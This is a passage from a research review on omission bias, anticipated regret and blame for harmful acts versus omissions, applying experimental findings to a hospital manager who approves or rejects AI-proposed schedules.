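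People who reason this way would excuse the manager for whatever would have happened without her. They would excuse her for refusing a plan that needs her consent, or for letting a bad plan go ahead when plans run unless vetoed. Physical movement mattered too, so a manager who clicks "reject" may be treated less leniently than one who ignores the request.

### A replication with one ending per reader

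Critics suspected that the difference depended on showing people the act and the omission together. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020) tested this in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios* by repeating the first experiment with 313 Americans recruited online. They registered their hypotheses in advance and showed each person only one ending of each story. On a scale of immorality from 0 to 100, participants rated John about 78 on average when he recommended the dressing and about 67 when he said nothing. They rated Ellen about 77 when she lied and about 65 when she stayed silent.

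Standardised, these differences are d = 0.45 and d = 0.47, where d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual ratings). As a measure of responsibility, subjects also said how much compensation the victim should receive, and they awarded more after an act (d = 0.53 for John and 0.40 for Ellen). Jamison and colleagues estimate that the differences in immorality were d = 1.21 and 1.46 in the original study, though they had to convert these from counts of subjects. The smaller figures are a better guide for the hospital manager, because her colleagues will see only the decision she made, not the alternatives beside it.

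However, people who see one ending at a time can assume different intentions for the act and the omission. Subjects thought that both characters intended more harm when they acted than when they didn't (d = 0.28 for John and 0.58 for Ellen). Some of the harsher judgment of acts could therefore be a sensible inference about motive, and that part might disappear if nobody suspected a manager of wanting her patients to suffer.

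The replication's question on "causality" asked whether John understood that his behaviour would affect Ivan, which is closer to foresight than to causation. The differences were also small (0.27 and 0.21), and the second was not statistically significant. The explanation that people think omissions don't cause outcomes therefore still depends mainly on the original study.

Although subjects blamed action more, they expected John and Ellen to regret silence slightly more than action (d = 0.18, which was not significant, and 0.26). By contrast, people usually expect an investor who switched shares to feel more regret than one who kept them. Jamison and colleagues suggest that readers may have imagined the schemers wishing they had done more to get their way, or may have been unwilling to believe a wrongdoer would feel remorse. Evidence that people blame acts more therefore doesn't establish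 that they regret acts more.

The difference in blame between harmful acts and omissions also appears for other offences, but its size varies. *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains* (DeScioli, Asao and Kurzban, 2012) compared a range of offences, excluding participants who saw nothing wrong with either the act or the omission. The average wrongness rating for injuring someone fell from 20 for an act to 12 for an omission. For littering it fell only from 12 to 10, and for a marijuana offence the difference was not significant.

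### The size of the effect

Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2021), in *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, pooled 49 effects from 21 samples in 13 articles. The average effect was g = 0.45 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77), where g is d corrected for small samples. If ratings follow a bell curve with equal spread, a person judging a harmful act will be harsher than another person judging the matching omission about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if the distinction made no difference. The ends of the interval correspond to 54% and 71%. A manager could expect to be judged somewhat more harshly for a harmful approval than for an equally harmful refusal, but many of her colleagues would judge the refusal more harshly.

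The results also varied widely around the average. *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality*, a poster by Yeung, Yay and Feldman on an earlier version of the analysis, attributed about 94% of the variation to real differences between studies and mentioned studies with almost no effect or a reversed one. The poster gave an average of 0.80 from the same number of samples and articles, so the estimate seems sensitive to how the analysis is done. In the published version, the type of outcome, the study design and the person's responsibilities all seemed to affect the result, but there were too few studies to be sure.

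Publication bias, the tendency of journals to favor positive results, may have inflated the figure. Tests for it had mixed results, and the effect remained after most corrections. *Footprint of publication selection bias on meta-analyses in medicine* (Bartoš, 2024) reports that correcting for this bias lowers the median effect in psychology meta-analyses from 0.37 to 0.26. A proportional cut would lower the 0.45 to about 0.32, and the 62% to 59%.

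The effect was weaker for decisions than for judgments of morality and blame. This matters because approvers make decisions that other people judge. Many people who would condemn a harmful act more than a harmful omission may still act when acting is the better option. The finding that people blame acts more therefore does not by itself show that approvers will refuse good plans.

However, people making imaginary choices in a laboratory usually don't have to answer to anyone, so the decision studies might underestimate the reluctance of an approver who fears blame. Approvers do have to answer to someone, like the takers who faced punishment in the dollar game from *The omission strategy*, but one game played for a dollar is weak evidence of how large the underestimate might be.

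### When punishment costs money

Handfield, Thrasher and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetry and symmetry of acts and omissions in punishment*, made people pay to punish other players instead of rating an imaginary schemer for free. In their main experiment, 210 people played in groups of five for points worth real money. One player could press a red button to gain 40 points, which cost another player, the victim, 120. Either of two other players could then restore the victim's loss by pressing a green button, which cost 40 points, split between them if both pressed. The victim therefore lost points only if one player took them and two others failed to help. In a second version, the harm required two takers and one player who failed to help.

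A bystander could then propose fines for the takers, for those who hadn't helped, or for both. If the victim agreed, the fines went ahead, and the bystander and the victim together gave up one point for every three points of fines. In rounds where harm occurred, bystanders proposed fining both groups about 35% of the time, only the takers 11% to 15% of the time, only those who hadn't helped 5% of the time, and no one just under half the time. Acts were punished somewhat more heavily than omissions. But of the 110 people who ever proposed a fine, 86 proposed one for an omission at least once, far more than Handfield and colleagues had expected.

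Afterwards, 51% of players said it was fairer to fine someone for taking than for failing to help, 30% said the two were equally fair, and 19% said it was fairer to fine the failure to help. The players who saw a difference in fairness accounted for most of the difference in fines. The gap in fines was wider in a second experiment with two takers and two potential helpers. Bystanders proposed an average fine of 4.2 for acts and 1.2 for omissions, though they still proposed to fine omissions in more than a third of rounds.

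Handfield and colleagues had suspected that people punish harmful acts more than omissions because there are usually fewer people to punish. If there is litter on a beach, one person dropped it, but everyone who walked past failed to pick it up. Enforcing a rule against dropping litter therefore takes far fewer punishments than enforcing a rule against walking past it. Players did punish people slightly less when responsibility was shared with someone else, but this reduction was about half as large as the extra punishment for acts.

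Unlike the people on the beach, an approver who refuses a plan may be the only person who could have let it go ahead. Everybody knows whom to punish, and punishing her takes little effort. The experiment therefore gives some reason to think that people will blame her for a harmful refusal. However, the players also knew exactly how much the victim had lost and that a green button would have restored it, whereas the hospital manager's critics would have only a forecast of what the refused schedule might have done.

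### Judging a decision by its result

Colleagues who look back on an approval usually know how it turned out. In 1988, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found that people rated the same decision as better made when its result was good, even though they knew everything the decision-maker had known at the time. This outcome bias could lead colleagues to judge the manager harshly after a bad result, even if they knew exactly what she knew when she approved the schedule.

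When people can see the inconsistency, few seem to judge someone more harshly because a scheme worked. Spranca and colleagues placed endings in which the scheme failed next to those in which it worked. Only 8 of the 57 students judged John more harshly when he won the match than when he lost it, and only 6 did the equivalent for Ellen. All of these students also judged acts more harshly than omissions in the same story, so the two habits may go together.

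When Jamison and colleagues showed each person only one ending, people judged Ellen more immoral if Peter got the fine than if Lyle did (d = 0.40), but whether John won made no significant difference to how immoral he seemed. Perhaps this was because Ivan had a stomach ache in either case, so even the supposedly harmless ending involved some harm. Immorality ratings for Ellen's silence averaged 57 when the right driver got the fine and 73 when the wrong one did, close to the 75 she received for a lie that had no effect. At least in that story, a bad outcome raised the rating about as much as lying instead of keeping quiet.

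Outcome bias can favour approval as well as refusal. It makes a reckless approval look wise if nothing goes wrong, so an approver who signs everything could build a flattering record if most plans succeed. It discourages approval when observers give more blame for a bad result than credit for a good one, because a refused plan usually has no visible result. But if a neighbouring hospital adopted the schedule and its waiting times fell, outcome bias would count against the manager who had refused it.

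### Is it a mistake to judge acts more harshly?

Spranca and colleagues think harmful acts and omissions are morally equivalent when intentions, knowledge and consequences are the same. They draw on the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who argued that the clearest difference between acts and omissions is the number of ways to carry them out. In their example, John has only a few ways to persuade Ivan to eat the harmful dressing, but countless ways to avoid warning him, such as talking about the weather or buttering his bread. It is hard to see why that number should matter morally. Utilitarians such as Peter Singer reach the same conclusion more directly, because they judge decisions by their expected consequences.

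On this view, people who judge harmful acts more harshly than harmful omissions are applying a good rule to cases it doesn't fit. Harmful acts usually involve worse intentions and more knowledge of the consequences than harmful omissions do. Someone who keeps to the rule when intentions and knowledge are equal is like a student who learns that the area of a parallelogram is base times height, then uses the same formula for a trapezoid. The rule is also convenient, because if people are responsible only for the harm they do, they don't have to worry about the harm they could prevent.

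Philosophers who defend the distinction between harmful acts and omissions can point to cases where it seems hard to give up. Philippa Foot imagined rescuers hurrying to save five people. It seems permissible for them to let a sixth person die elsewhere because they don't have time to save everyone, but wrong to drive over a person trapped on the road, even though one person dies and five live in both cases. Spranca and colleagues answer that such pairs often differ in other ways, and that philosophers' intuitions can be biased too. More surveys won't settle the disagreement, because both sides already accept that many people draw the distinction. *Deontological and Altruistic Guilt Feelings*, a paper on two kinds of guilt, concludes that it isn't psychologists' role to decide which morality is better.

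Even if Foot is right, her principle may not support refusing the hospital schedule. Giving an operating slot to one patient instead of another looks more like failing to rescue someone than like driving over him. Anyone defending the refusal would have to argue that the sixty patients have a claim to the slots they already hold.

A different defence is that omissions are harder to prove. Someone who says nothing may not have noticed the danger, or may have been too frightened to speak, so punishing everyone whose silence led to harm would punish many innocent people. DeScioli, Bruening and Kurzban tested this idea in 2011 using stories in which a person lets someone die. When the person had pressed a button that had no effect on the victim but left evidence of a choice not to help, subjects condemned him as harshly as someone who had killed.

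Spranca and colleagues found little support for the related idea that people judge wrongdoing more harshly when others could notice it. Only 4 of their 27 subjects thought that taking a stranger's change from a shop counter was worse if others could notice. But both versions of the theft were actions, and people might be influenced by evidence without regarding it as a moral reason.

If leniency towards omissions depends on doubt about whether the person chose them, it should be weaker for a manager who approves or rejects AI plans through software. The system can record that she opened the plan, read the forecast and clicked "reject" at a particular time, so she couldn't claim she never noticed the choice.

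## Experiments on personal choices and anticipated regret

The people who rated John and Ellen were judging somebody else's behaviour. An approver makes the choice herself, and the regret she expects to feel may keep her from approving a plan even if nobody would blame her. Psychologists have studied anticipated regret mainly with stories about parents, investors and football coaches.

### The vaccination task

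In *Reluctance to vaccinate*, Ritov and Baron (1990) asked students about a flu that kills 10 of every 10,000 children. A vaccine prevents the flu completely, but its side effects kill some children, not necessarily the ones the flu would have killed. Someone who only wanted fewer deaths would accept any vaccine that killed 9 or fewer in 10,000.

In the first experiment, 53 undergraduates gave the highest death rate at which the government should still make the vaccine compulsory. Only 9% accepted 9 deaths or more, 57% answered between 1 and 8, and 23% would tolerate none. When Ritov and Baron asked them to suppose that the vaccine would kill only children who would have died of the flu anyway, 47% accepted the maximum, although the net number of lives saved was the same. Raising the price from $2 to $10 per child changed very few answers, so cost doesn't explain the reluctance. The hospital's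 sixty delayed patients resemble the first version, because the new schedule could harm people who would have been fine under the old one.

In the second experiment, 28 students decided whether to vaccinate their own one-year-old and whether to support a law requiring the vaccine. Ritov and Baron excluded four of them for misunderstanding the task. The table gives the average number of deaths per 10,000 vaccinated children that the other 24 would accept in five of the eight versions.

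| Version of the story | Own child | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| Only 1 child in 100 can die from the flu, and no test can show which | 5.5 | 6.3 |
| Only 1 child in 100 can die from the vaccine, and no test can show which | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| The same, with the explanation that these children have too much of a certain body chemical | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| The vaccine has no side effects but sometimes fails, so some vaccinated children die from the flu | 7.1 | 6.8 |

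Hearing about a group vulnerable to the vaccine made the students less willing to vaccinate, even though the overall risk was the same and no parent could find out whether their child belonged to the group. Ritov and Baron call this an effect of ambiguity, meaning that people notice that information is missing. Looking for missing information before acting is usually sensible, and they think people apply this habit even when they can't get the information. Hearing about a group vulnerable to the flu made no significant difference, so the students did not apply the habit to the choice not to vaccinate.

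One possible explanation is that parents assume the worst and imagine their own child in the vulnerable group. If so, they should be more reluctant when the vaccine is more dangerous to that group. In another experiment, Ritov and Baron varied the group's death rate between 1% and 10% and found no sign that reluctance rose with it.

An AI system that lists every risk factor it couldn't measure might therefore have its plans rejected more often than one that reports only the total risk, even if both totals are correct. The manager might pay much less attention to similar gaps in what she knows about the old schedule, such as which waiting patients are getting worse. Her hesitation would be reasonable if a pilot could provide the information missing from the plan, but in the vaccine story there was no way to get the missing information.

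Some students in a pilot study explained their reluctance in terms of responsibility. One wrote, "It would have been my fault if the child died from the vaccine."

The experiment that varied the group's death rate produced the most dramatic figures. Forty people wrote down how many children in 100,000 the flu would have to kill before they would use a vaccine that killed 10. The average answer was 2,584. Ritov and Baron call this an "immense omission bias", but the average shows little about what a typical subject would do, because a single answer of 100,000 would have raised it by 2,500.

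### The dispute over the vaccination task

Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, doubted that these studies had shown a general reluctance to vaccinate, or that such a reluctance would be a bias. They asked 103 students and 192 other adults whether they would vaccinate when the disease and the vaccine carried balanced risks. A clear majority in both groups chose the vaccine, whereas a general preference for inaction should have led most of them to refuse it. Two further experiments identified problems with the earlier measures that could have made most people appear to oppose vaccination.

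One weakness of the 1990 scale is that the best answer was at or near the top, so anyone who misread the question or picked a number in the middle looked reluctant to vaccinate. Ritov and Baron wrote that most of their subjects showed no bias, which is hard to reconcile with their first experiment, in which only 9% accepted the highest risk.

Connolly and Reb found that people's vaccination intentions depended on which bad outcome they expected to regret more. This led some to vaccinate and others to refuse. When they asked people to explain their choices, few mentioned acting or not acting. They concluded that there was no convincing evidence that a general omission bias plays an important role in vaccination decisions.

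Baron and Ritov (2004), in *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*, replied with new data that again showed omission bias. They also found a small preference for whatever was normal, but it could not explain the omission bias. Some subjects preferred action, and Baron and Ritov argued that omission bias is a concern even if only a substantial minority of people show it.

The two sides disagree less than this suggests, since a minority can be biased while most people vaccinate. The effect of a biased minority at the hospital depends on how many people have to approve a plan. If one approver in five would reject a good plan because of this bias, a single approver would let through 80% of good plans, but if five people had to approve independently, only about a third would pass.

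Baron and Ritov also concluded that the bias depends largely on whether a person causes harm directly or indirectly, and less on whether the person acts. A vaccine that kills a child causes the harm directly. The hospital's schedule harms patients only because their illnesses progress while they wait, so the manager should be less reluctant to act than the parent. An AI plan to change drug doses would be closer to the vaccine.

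Studies of real parents give the minority view some support. In *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, Asch, Baron and colleagues surveyed 200 subscribers to a magazine that had published articles for and against the whooping cough vaccine, and about half replied. Parents who had not vaccinated their children, or did not plan to, were more likely to show omission bias, and their beliefs about the vaccine's dangers did not fully explain this. Readers of such a magazine may be unusually interested in the controversy, however. In *When taking action means accepting responsibility*, parents with a stronger omission bias gave vaccination a lower priority, apparently because they expected to feel more to blame for side effects. Both findings are correlations, and parents' existing distrust of vaccines may influence their answers about hypothetical ones.

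### Knowing how the choice turned out

If fear of regret contributes to the reluctance, people's choices should depend on whether they expect to learn the outcome. Ritov and Baron (1995) found that subjects tolerated less risk from a vaccine when the decision-maker would know the outcome of vaccinating or not vaccinating.

This suggests a problem with sending the manager reports on what happened after each decision. If she responds like these subjects, the reports may make her more cautious about approving, perhaps because a death after an approval would still feel more like her doing than a death after a rejection. In the simplest version of regret theory, learning the result whichever way she decides would not change her choice.

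The same study included a case in which people favoured acting. A decision-maker could change a production process or leave it alone. Subjects thought changing it was the better decision when the decision-maker didn't know the result or knew it was an improvement. They viewed the change less favourably once the decision-maker learned that the other option would have led to an even better result. Similarly, a manager who approves one of five schedules might see waiting times fall and still regret her choice after learning that another schedule would have reduced them further.

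### Investors and football coaches

The usual evidence that people regret actions more than omissions is Kahneman and Tversky's story about Paul and George. Both men own shares in company A and would have been better off with company B, but Paul had owned his shares all along and George had switched from company B. The difference in the regret people expect the two men to feel can therefore come only from how each came to own his shares.

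But George both acted and changed course. Sepehrinia, Nejat and Baniyaghoub (2023), in *Impact of Actor's Initial State of Engagement in a Course of Action*, separated these in a study of Iranian adults. Some read about people who already had an investment, a job, a course or a party to attend, and either switched to another or stayed. Others read about people who had none of these and either started something or didn't. When the outcome was bad, readers expected more regret from action than inaction if acting meant switching (d = 0.58). If acting meant starting something, the difference was small and not statistically significant (d = 0.16). Each of these results came from only about 40 people.

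Approving an AI plan to phone patients after they go home may bring less extra regret than approving one to replace an operating schedule. At a hospital where nobody makes these calls yet, the plan would start something new rather than change course.

Feldman's football coaches, who either changed their teams or kept them the same, first appeared in four experiments in *The Inaction Effect in the Psychology of Regret* (Zeelenberg, van den Bos and colleagues, 2002). In the first experiment, 165 Dutch students read that both teams had lost their latest match. A third of the students also read that both teams had won the previous match, a third read that both had lost it, and the rest read nothing about it. Three of the experiments asked which coach would feel more regret under these three conditions, and together they gave the following results.

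| Previous match | More regret for the coach who changed his team | More regret for the coach who changed nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Won | 91% | 9% |
| Not mentioned | 78% | 22% |
| Lost | 31% | 69% |

Zeelenberg and colleagues explain the reversal through responsibility. In the second experiment, 75 students rated how responsible each coach was for the latest defeat, on a scale from 1 to 7. After an earlier loss, the coach who had changed nothing averaged 5.2 and the coach who had made changes averaged 3.2. These ratings statistically accounted for the effect of the earlier match on regret. But responsibility can't be the whole explanation, because when the story didn't mention an earlier match, both coaches averaged 4.0 and 19 of 25 students still expected the one who had made changes to feel more regret.

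A previous failure is a reason to act only if it shows that something is wrong with the present arrangement. In the third experiment, both coaches led amateur teams. When the teams had just lost to other amateurs, 38 of 50 students expected the coach who then changed nothing to feel more regret. When the teams had lost to top professionals, the students split almost evenly, 27 to 23. Similarly, the manager would probably be less inclined to replace the schedule after deaths on the hospital's waiting list if a flu epidemic had caused similar deaths at every hospital.

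The fourth experiment compared regret with disappointment. After an earlier loss, 32 of 50 students expected the coach who had changed nothing to feel more regret, but 37 of 50 expected more disappointment from the coach who had made changes and so had raised his hopes. This is a problem for studies that ask only how bad someone would feel, including Ritov and Baron's ranking of the four investors, because the answers may combine the two emotions.

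Zeelenberg and colleagues add that in some jobs, action is the norm. A firefighter who does nothing at a fire probably feels more regret, and gets more blame, than one who tries and fails. An approver's job description could have a similar effect. A manager responsible for shortening waiting lists may expect to regret rejecting an AI's proposed schedule, while a safety officer may expect to regret approving it.

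People's regrets about their own lives show a smaller difference between action and inaction than these stories do. In *A very public replication of the temporal pattern to people's regrets*, 1,284 people thought about their biggest regrets from the past few days, and 58% were more troubled by something they had done than by something they hadn't. Among 1,316 others who thought about their whole lives, the figure was 51%. Zeelenberg and colleagues suggest that real regrets might differ less because people usually know why they made their own choices and can defend them, while readers of a story don't know why one coach changed his team and the other didn't.

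### Choices that a person can justify

Reb and Connolly (2007) test this idea directly in *The Effects of Action, Normality, and Decision Carefulness on Anticipated Regret*. They start from a theory that divides regret into regret over a bad outcome and self-blame for a poor decision. A mother whose child falls ill will regret the outcome whatever she did, but she may blame herself much less if she decided carefully.

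In their first study, 76 students read about two mothers deciding whether to vaccinate against a flu. The vaccine and the flu were equally risky and equally unpleasant. Both mothers made the same choice, which was common among the people one mother knew and uncommon among the people the other knew. Both children were very sick for almost three weeks. The students imagined themselves as each mother in turn. They expected more regret after the unusual choice, as norm theory predicts, but differences in how justifiable the choices seemed to them helped explain this.

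The second study found that people expected more regret after a careless decision than after a careful one. In the third, participants learned both how carefully someone had decided and how usual the choice was, and only care affected the regret they expected. This result challenges norm theory, which would predict that an unusual choice would affect expected regret in that study too.

A hospital could use this finding by giving the manager time to question the forecast and record her reasons. That should reduce the regret she expects from either answer and make her less likely to choose one just because it feels safer. But a choice that is easy to defend can still be a poor one. Reb and Connolly describe a 1992 experiment by Itamar Simonson where shoppers who had been thinking about regret more often chose a Sony product over a cheaper one from an unknown brand. A manager worried about regret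 might likewise choose a well-known supplier's AI system and approve a weaker plan.

Reb and Connolly also distinguish what people can justify to themselves from what they can justify to others. A mother who refuses a vaccine because of a dream may feel fully justified but give other people a different reason. The hospital manager might have a much better private reason for approving a plan, such as having been impressed by the system's forecasts for years. She might still expect trouble explaining this to an inquiry, and reducing her own regret wouldn't remove that fear.

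### Regret about not protecting one's health

In many health decisions, people expect to regret inaction more than action. Sepehrinia and colleagues report that a 2016 meta-analysis by Noel Brewer, Jessica DeFrank and Melissa Gilkey found this pattern, and that anticipated regret about not acting predicted what people did better than anticipated regret about acting. Brewer and colleagues attributed this to people facing more criticism from medical authorities, and blaming themselves more, when they don't act.

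Reviews of vaccination against human papillomavirus (HPV), which can cause cervical cancer, report similar results. *Anticipated Affect That Encourages or Discourages Human Papillomavirus Vaccination* found five surveys that related people's intentions to the regret they expected if they weren't vaccinated. In all five, people who expected more regret were more willing to have the vaccine, though in one this was true only for men. In four other studies, people who expected more regret were also more likely to report having been vaccinated. Reb and Connolly cite a 2004 study of parents in which anticipated regret was the strongest predictor of immunising a child, accounting for 57% of the variance, compared with 1% for demographic variables.

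Some of these correlations may arise because intentions affect anticipated regret. Someone who already plans to have a vaccine has a good reason to say she would regret missing it. But the HPV review also found two intervention studies in which anticipated regret about not vaccinating increased people's intention to vaccinate, so anticipated regret probably has some influence of its own.

For the hospital, the explanation matters more than the size of the correlation. Doctors recommend vaccines, so a patient who refuses one goes against official advice. If the hospital's board had endorsed AI scheduling and asked about every refusal, the manager might expect more regret from refusing. That pressure would also make it harder for her to refuse a bad plan.

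### Attention to the option not chosen

A person who clicks "reject" can describe what she regrets as rejecting the plan or as failing to approve it. In *What You See is What You Regret*, Petrova, Madibekov and colleagues (2026) make the same point about Paul and George. Paul could regret choosing to stay with company A, and George could regret failing to keep his shares in company B. They propose that the difference between the two kinds of regret depends less on whether a person acts than on which options have the person's attention.

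Two studies, with 52 and 98 Americans recruited online, measured regret in games where every player acted. Players bet on one of 36 numbers, and on some rounds the screen listed a few numbers as "hot". After losing, players rated from 0 to 100 how much they regretted choosing their own number (commission regret) and how much they regretted not choosing the winning one (omission regret).

Players reported more regret of both kinds when the winner was a hot number they had passed over than when the screen listed no hot numbers. The increase averaged about 5.5 points in the first study, but this could have been due to chance. It averaged about 3.7 points in the second, where the evidence was stronger. Regret fell as the list of hot numbers grew. In a third study, 48 people looked for emeralds under 36 blocks. On some rounds they first picked a shortlist of blocks to consider, which raised their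 regret by about 7 points.

Omission regret was higher than commission regret in all three studies, by about 8 to 16 points. This doesn't contradict the story about the investors, because "omission" here means not choosing a particular option, and every player had made a choice. The questions' wording may also explain part of the gap, since only the omission regret question reminded players which option had won.

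The finding about attention is more useful for designing an approval screen. If an AI system shows its recommended schedule beside a single runner-up, the manager may later regret passing over the runner-up more than if it had been one of eight. A large panel describing everything the plan would improve could make her expect more regret if she refuses it. But the measured effects were modest, and the players had only a few cents at stake.

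### What an approver's choice adds

People tend to expect more regret when they depart from what is normal or what they can justify. Depending on the setting, that can mean either approving or refusing a plan, so the evidence doesn't support a general prediction that regret will make people reject AI plans. A prediction about a particular hospital would have to start from how well the old schedule has worked, what staff there normally do and what the manager's job requires.

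The experiments leave out much of the situation of a manager deciding whether to approve an AI plan. Ritov and Baron asked subjects to accept exact death rates as true, but the manager has only a forecast and may reject the plan because she doubts the forecast. In the coach and investor stories, readers also predicted how somebody else would feel, and people can be poor judges of their own future regret, let alone a stranger's.

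The consequences also fall on different people. A parent who loses a child after a vaccination suffers the loss as well as the regret, while the hospital manager may never meet the patients her decision harms. This could weaken her regret, making it easier for her to choose the plan with the better expected outcome, or to protect her career instead.

Ritov and Baron's question about a law comes closest to an approver's position, because it concerned other people's children. The students tolerated about the same vaccine risk as they did for their own child, which suggests that deciding for strangers doesn't by itself remove the reluctance to vaccinate. But the same 24 students answered both questions in one session, which may have encouraged them to be consistent. They also only said whether they would support the law, and none would have had to explain a death to the child's parents.

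## Experiments with people who decide for others

Zikmund-Fisher, Sarr and colleagues (2006), in *A matter of perspective*, compared decisions for oneself with decisions for others. Unlike Ritov and Baron, they gave each person only one role. The 2,399 people in their demographically stratified internet sample imagined being a patient, a parent deciding for a child, a physician treating one patient or a medical director writing treatment guidelines. Everyone read one scenario about a deadly flu and another about a slow-growing cancer. In both, doing nothing carried a 10% risk of death, while the vaccine or the chemotherapy carried a 5% risk, according to Patient Care Online's *Making Theoretical Avian Flu Vaccine Choices*.

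| Imagined role | Chose the vaccine | Chose chemotherapy |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | 48% | 60% |
| Parent | 57% | 72% |
| Physician | 73% | 68% |
| Medical director | 63% | 68% |

People in all three responsible roles chose the active treatment significantly more often than people who imagined being the patient. The medical director's role is the closest to the hospital manager's, yet 37% of people in that role chose the option with twice the risk of death from the flu. They were also less willing to recommend the vaccine than people who imagined treating one patient. Picturing a particular patient may help, but this difference didn't appear in the cancer scenario, so a hospital shouldn't rely on it.

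People in the responsible roles also reported stronger emotional reactions, and people with stronger reactions chose the active treatment slightly more often. The study didn't manipulate emotion, so the feelings may not have caused the choices. If feeling for patients does make people more willing to act, a manager who never meets her patients may be more inclined to refuse.

The active option was also the safer one in both scenarios, so the result has two possible explanations. People may care less about avoiding action when they decide for others, or they may be more protective of other people's lives than of their own. A survey of real doctors supports the second explanation. Ubel, Angott and Zikmund-Fisher (2011), in *Physicians Recommend Different Treatments for Patients Than They Would Choose for Themselves*, gave US primary care physicians a scenario about either colon cancer or bird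 flu. In the cancer scenario, 38% would have chosen for themselves the treatment with more deaths but fewer side effects, while 25% recommended it to a patient. In the flu scenario, 63% would have chosen the option with more deaths for themselves, while 49% recommended it to a patient. Both options in the cancer scenario were treatments, so a preference for inaction can't explain the difference there.

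A Norwegian survey, *Citizen attitudes to non-treatment decision making*, found that people accepted withholding treatment more readily for themselves than for the patients in its stories. The paper suggests that respondents did not want to be responsible for another person's death. They seemed to feel responsible even though withholding treatment is an omission.

If the manager's main concern is to protect her patients, she will choose whichever schedule she thinks is safer. Responsibility for them could therefore make her more willing to approve a plan if she trusts its forecast, and less willing if she doubts it.

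### Lung specialists

Most participants asked to imagine being a physician in these experiments have no medical training. For *Omission bias and decision making in pulmonary and critical care medicine*, Aberegg, Haponik and Terry (2005) instead sent a survey to 500 randomly chosen members of the American College of Chest Physicians. The 125 who replied read three cases, each in one of two randomly assigned versions.

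In the first case, a patient was unlikely to have a blood clot in the lungs, and the doctors could send the patient home or look further for a clot. When another doctor had already ordered the tests, so that they would go ahead unless the respondent stopped them, 71% chose to continue. When nobody had ordered them, 53% chose to start. In the second case, a patient was in septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by infection, and the doctors decided whether to insert a catheter into a large vein. When the patient was already receiving a drug to raise blood pressure and the doctors could leave things as they were, 50% made what the study considered the worse choice, compared with 29% in the version without that option.

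The third case showed no clear effect. The doctors read about a hypothetical trial in which a common treatment turned out to be harmful, then decided whether to prescribe tube feeding. Of those who read one version, 54% prescribed it, compared with 50% of those who read the other. *Omission bias influences the medical decisions of pulmonary specialists* (Aberegg and Terry, 2004), an earlier poster on the same survey, explains that the versions differed in whether treatment had started, but both offered a choice between acting and not acting. It concludes that the current state of affairs made no difference once the act-omission distinction was held constant. This agrees with Ritov and Baron's results, but only about 60 doctors read each version, and by a rough calculation the true difference could be around 20 points. The evidence from the first case is also weak (p = 0.048), especially as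 it was one of three comparisons.

In the blood clot case, inaction led to more medicine. The same could happen in a hospital where an AI system ordered tests unless a doctor cancelled them, because doctors might let unnecessary tests go ahead. Requiring doctors to order each test themselves could reduce that problem but might lead them to miss tests that patients need.

Later research on omission bias in emergency medicine does little to show how general these results are. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care*, a review of decisions made before patients reach hospital, found only three articles on the bias. One was a case report about a 15-year-old boy whose doctors recalled giving more weight to bleeding from a blood-thinning drug than to the danger of a spreading clot.

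Christakis and Asch (1993), in *Biases in how physicians choose to withdraw life support*, found that physicians preferred to withdraw recently started treatments rather than longstanding ones, and to withdraw support for organs that had failed naturally rather than because of medical treatment. If managers behave similarly, the hospital's manager may find an AI schedule harder to cancel the longer it has been running, or when errors in the schedule have caused the problem.

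### Whether a duty to decide makes refusal blameworthy

The manager's colleagues may be less willing to excuse a harmful omission because of her position. In *Social roles and the moral judgment of acts and omissions*, Haidt and Baron (1996) ran three experiments in which people read stories and judged someone who harmed another person through an act, such as lying, or an equivalent omission, such as deliberately withholding the truth. The stories varied in how close the two people were (friends or strangers, for instance) and in whether one had authority over the other.

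People judged acts more harshly than omissions overall, but the difference was larger when the role of the person being judged carried little responsibility. When the role carried more responsibility, people seemed to pay more attention to the outcome and less to whether the person had broken a rule against doing harm. They would presumably excuse a stranger who kept quiet about a used car's faults more readily than a friend who did the same.

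A duty to decide doesn't oblige an approver to say yes, so people won't necessarily blame her for every refusal. If the hospital requires the manager to answer each proposal within a week, she can fulfil that duty by considering a plan and refusing it, but not by ignoring it. Refusing a good plan is a failure of duty only if her job also makes her responsible for the benefits that patients lose, which a safety officer's job would not.

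Responsibility probably reduces the difference in how people judge harmful acts and omissions without removing it, since Spranca and colleagues' subjects still rated harmful treatment by a public health official as worse than harmful inaction.

Authority can also increase the blame for approving a harmful plan. In *A new look at the attribution of moral responsibility* (Willemsen, Newen and Kaspar, 2018), 209 people read about a technician who suggests a cheaper spare part to a company manager. The part will either raise or lower emissions, and both men say they don't care about the environment. In some versions the manager decides to install the part, and in others the technician decides.

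Participants blamed the manager more than the technician for harming the environment and praised the manager less for helping it. They blamed the manager more even when the technician made the decision, although they thought the two had contributed about equally to the harm. Kaspar and colleagues had found the same pattern in Germany and the United Arab Emirates in 2016.

The manager in this experiment gets a large share of the blame for harm and a small share of the credit for benefits, the combination that made refusal attractive in the threshold calculation. But nobody in the story refuses a beneficial proposal, so the experiment can't show how much blame a refusal would bring. People may also have judged the manager more harshly than they would judge someone who had weighed the risks, because he was openly indifferent to the environment.

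*Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents* (2020) separates deciding from carrying out a decision. Participants read about one company that made decisions about a faulty oil rig and another that installed it, and held the first more responsible. In a second experiment and a direct replication, participants blamed people who decided on an action for its bad results but did not praise them for good results from the same action. They did not show this asymmetry when judging people who only carried out the decision. An approver may think of herself as one step in a process while others see her as the person who decided.

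### Choosing an omission when others can punish

People might also choose omissions because they expect a lighter punishment. *The omission strategy* tested this with a dollar game. In the first experiment, a taker could only take 10 cents, take 90 cents or let time run out. Without a fair option, taking 90 cents may have seemed less wrong than usual, so DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban ran the game again with 186 people and let takers split the dollar evenly.

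| Taker's choice | No punishment possible | Punishment possible | Average deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take 10 cents | 6% | 6% | 2 cents |
| Take 50 cents | 32% | 17% | 11 cents |
| Take 90 cents | 41% | 29% | 24 cents |
| Let time run out and get 85 cents | 21% | 49% | 16 cents |

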